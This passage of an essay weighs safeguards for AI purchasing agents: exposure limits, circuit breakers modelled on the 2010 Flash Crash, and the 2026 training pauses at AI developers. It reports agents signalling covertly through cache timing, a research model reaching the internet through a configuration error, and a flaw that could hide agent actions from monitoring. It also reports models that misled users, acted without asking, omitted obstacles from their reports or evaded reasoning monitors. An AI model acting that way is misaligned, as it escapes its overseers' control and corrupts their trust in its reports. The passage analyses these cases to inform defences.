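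Using a stronger agent adds little to the cost of a large purchase. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a million input tokens cost $8 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 with the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. In the 50-step server purchase described earlier, the model reads 2.55 million tokens, so Astra would cost about $15 more, not counting output tokens or discounts for repeated text. The upgrade pays for itself if it prevents a $600 overcharge in one purchase out of 40. For a $12 item that needed an equally long negotiation, the upgrade would cost more than the item. Astra also may not bargain better than Sol, since general capability predicted bargaining results poorly, and even a better bargainer may obey a planted instruction.

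Disclosing test results could help buyers choose an agent, provided the results cover bargaining and resistance to attack as well as general ability. But a public list of which buyer runs which model would help a seller that has found a flaw in one model identify the buyers it could exploit. The marketplace can avoid this by publishing results for each model and keeping buyers' choices private.

Approval steps depend on the quality of the review. If a reviewer costs $10 per purchase and catches half of all $600 overcharges, the formula gives a limit of about 3%. A tired reviewer who catches only one in 20 raises the limit to 33%, so the step would waste money in most markets. Cooling-off periods have a similar weakness. The participants in Project Deal did not notice that weaker agents had cost them money, and an extra day to think would not have helped them notice. Showing the buyer what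 others paid for the same servers would make either measure more useful.

A limit on exposure works partly by slowing losses while people respond. In the earlier example, a seller overcharged 20 buyers a day by $600 each. Suppose a chart of prices raises an alarm after ten overpriced deals, and the operator needs another day to act. Buyers lose $6,000 before the alarm and $12,000 after it. If all buyers on the same model could together make only five purchases a day from a new seller, the alarm would come after two days instead of half a day. They would still lose $6,000 before it, but only $3,000 in the day after. The limit would have to cover these buyers collectively, because a separate limit on each buyer would not prevent any of these losses.

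Quarantine requires cutting all of an agent's connections, including ones its operator does not know about. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's test agents found a way to communicate by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. On a marketplace, messages, shared files and standing instructions are more likely routes. The operator also has to check the agents that recently read the quarantined agent's output, or one of them may reintroduce the same instruction.

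### Circuit breakers and the Flash Crash

A halt that requires a human decision may come too late when agents act within seconds. Stock exchanges avoid this delay with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Hammond and colleagues recommend learning from how financial markets regulate interacting systems, and circuit breakers are the most direct example.

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down by over 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the two US market regulators, describes what happened. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency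 traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

At 2:45:28, a rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and then recovered. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, where more than 20,000 trades, later cancelled by the exchanges, were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The cause remains in dispute. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day, but economists disagree about how much they contributed.

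The market-wide halt never took effect, because it required the Dow Jones index to fall 10%. Under the limits in place since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. If it falls 20% at any time, trading stops for the rest of the day. Separate price bands can pause trading in a single share for five minutes.

A known limit may cause the halt it is meant to prevent. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders who fear being locked in have a reason to sell early, which pushes the price towards the limit. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the day's loss reached 7% within about two minutes of the market reopening from the first halt. The regulator suspended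 the system that evening, after four trading days.

China's two limits were close together in a volatile market, and bad news arrived at the same time, so the episode does not prove that the rush caused the closure. American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, and their own working group found little sign of a rush before the halts. The effect seems to depend on how far apart the limits are and how long traders expect a halt to last.

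Agents could react more strongly to a known limit, since a program can calculate how close the market is to it and act at once. A seller that knew the marketplace would halt after 50 suspicious deals in an hour could stop at 49. Hiding the limit, as Reid and colleagues advise for some circuit breakers, makes it harder to race towards the limit or stop just short of it, but honest members then cannot plan for a halt. Slowing trade in stages avoids some of this problem because agents have no single limit to race towards.

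The five-second E-Mini halt gave buyers time to reconsider prices that many already thought were too low. A pause that short would not help an agent with a planted instruction, because the agent would still obey it when trading resumed. On an agent marketplace, the halt has to last long enough for someone to revoke credentials or remove the instruction. It also has to stop the harmful activity. A circuit breaker that blocked payments but not messages would stop overcharging but let a planted instruction spread.

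Whether an automatic breaker is worthwhile depends on its false alarm rate. Suppose a $1,000,000 attack begins in one hour out of every 2,000, and the breaker trips in 90% of those hours and 0.5% of all others. It trips about 48 times a year, and about 8% of those trips are responses to real attacks. This costs roughly $950,000 a year and prevents losses of about $3.2 million. If the breaker tripped in 2% of the hours without an attack, only 2.2% of its trips would be responses to real attacks, and it would cost more than it saved.

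### Restrictions and pauses in 2026

AI developers made several precautionary choices in 2026 that affected everyone who uses their models. The table shows the main ones at OpenAI.

| Measure | Trigger | Threshold set in advance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development of GPT-6 Astra and limited access to its cyber functions (August and September) | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Yes | Release with restrictions, then a separate model for authorised security work |
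| Two-week pause in some training (announced in August) | The Hugging Face break-in and the tests of Astra | Only for Astra's capability | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Pause in training the most capable models (late September) | A research model reached the internet | No published threshold for a pause this broad | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | The model overstepped its authority and misreported its work | An internal standard without a published limit | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

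Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April to selected organisations for defensive security work, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said that its scaling policy did not require the restriction, so the company was making a judgement about one model rather than applying a threshold.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case in which the rule for precautions was written beforehand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. A model is Critical in computer security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

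On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. The evidence that Astra had reached the level came 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Among other things, the model had broken out of a protected browser and run commands on the computer. Because OpenAI had acted on the possibility, the stricter controls covered those 25 days of development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

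OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. For other users, it relied on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate classifiers were meant to catch some of the rest. In November the company added GPT-6 Cyber. Riley explains in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company trained this model to attack only targets that a researcher is authorised to test.

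OpenAI tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both of which count as Critical, and acknowledged that this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Infobae reports that in a test with recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol offers nearly the same skill as the flagship at a quarter of the price, so a restriction on the flagship alone would not have been enough.

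The August training pause had a less precise trigger. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The framework covered Astra's capability, but not what to do when models already in testing attack another company. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

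Five weeks later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after agents had tested the new defences. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents got some access to the internet through flaws in almost every one. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains these models without any live internet access.

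Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs by late October.

OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate matter. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without asking, and used outside services when doing so could be risky. These are the faults that would matter most in an agent handling a company's money. The model's successor came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

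The successor may have some of the same faults. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. It is also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. It may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a published limit for misreporting, outsiders can't tell whether the new model met the standard that the old one failed.

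### Objections to precaution

Precautions cost money even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, and it acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work. When a monitor flags a task in ChatGPT, the user can review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. A false alarm could therefore stop a purchasing agent halfway through a negotiation.

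These losses belong in C, as do the flaws that defenders miss because a model refuses to help them. Counting them sometimes leads to a narrower measure. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, gives authorised researchers a capability that would be dangerous to offer to everyone. In a marketplace, requiring approval only for new sellers may prevent most of the harm that requiring it for all sellers would prevent, with a small fraction of the burden.

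Competition is a harder objection because it can reduce e as well as raise C. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's continued acceleration. If attackers can use a rival's model, restricting one company's model prevents less harm. Even if no rival is careless, open-weight models catch up with the cyber skills of closed models in four to seven months, according to measurements made in 2026.

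A few months are still useful if defenders spend them repairing software, but this does not happen automatically. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The developers had corrected the underlying error in February but released no new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw months later.

Common standards would remove more of the disadvantage. Several developers already promise to stop work if a dangerous capability appears before they have safeguards for it, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this promise as one their policies share. Their thresholds differ, however. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide limits.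 Its proposal doesn't specify who would enforce them. So far, each company has decided for itself when to slow down. Anthropic, for example, delayed the early training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

Marketplaces face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If one introduces a cooling-off period, impatient sellers can move to another. Measures that buyers value, such as refunds after a proven overcharge, may attract enough business to make up for the sellers who leave. Other measures will probably need an agreement between marketplaces.

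Critics also object that a vague trigger lets a company stop and restart whenever it likes. OpenAI says it will keep training without internet access until better safeguards justify a change, but Engadget notes that the company has not described those safeguards. Even the definition of Critical requires someone to decide how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's leaders may also reject the recommendations of the group that applies the framework, although a board committee oversees them.

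A numerical trigger can be worse than a vague one if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI proposes to base common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the data but notes that scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens, and that the measure covers only the first phase of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of what made GPT-5.2 more capable as an agent. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which helps, but outsiders cannot yet verify its figures.

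A workable trigger may have to combine a measurement with a judgement, and the company then needs to say beforehand who makes the judgement and what happens if they are unsure. OpenAI did this for Astra, where a judgement of "cannot rule out" was enough to start the stricter controls. OpenAI has been less exact about how restrictions end.

The server marketplace can do better on both points because prices are easier to measure than intelligence. Its members could agree to stop trading in a type of server when the price chart passes its limit. A named member of staff would then have 30 minutes to examine the deals, and trading would resume after an hour unless that person recorded a reason to extend the halt.
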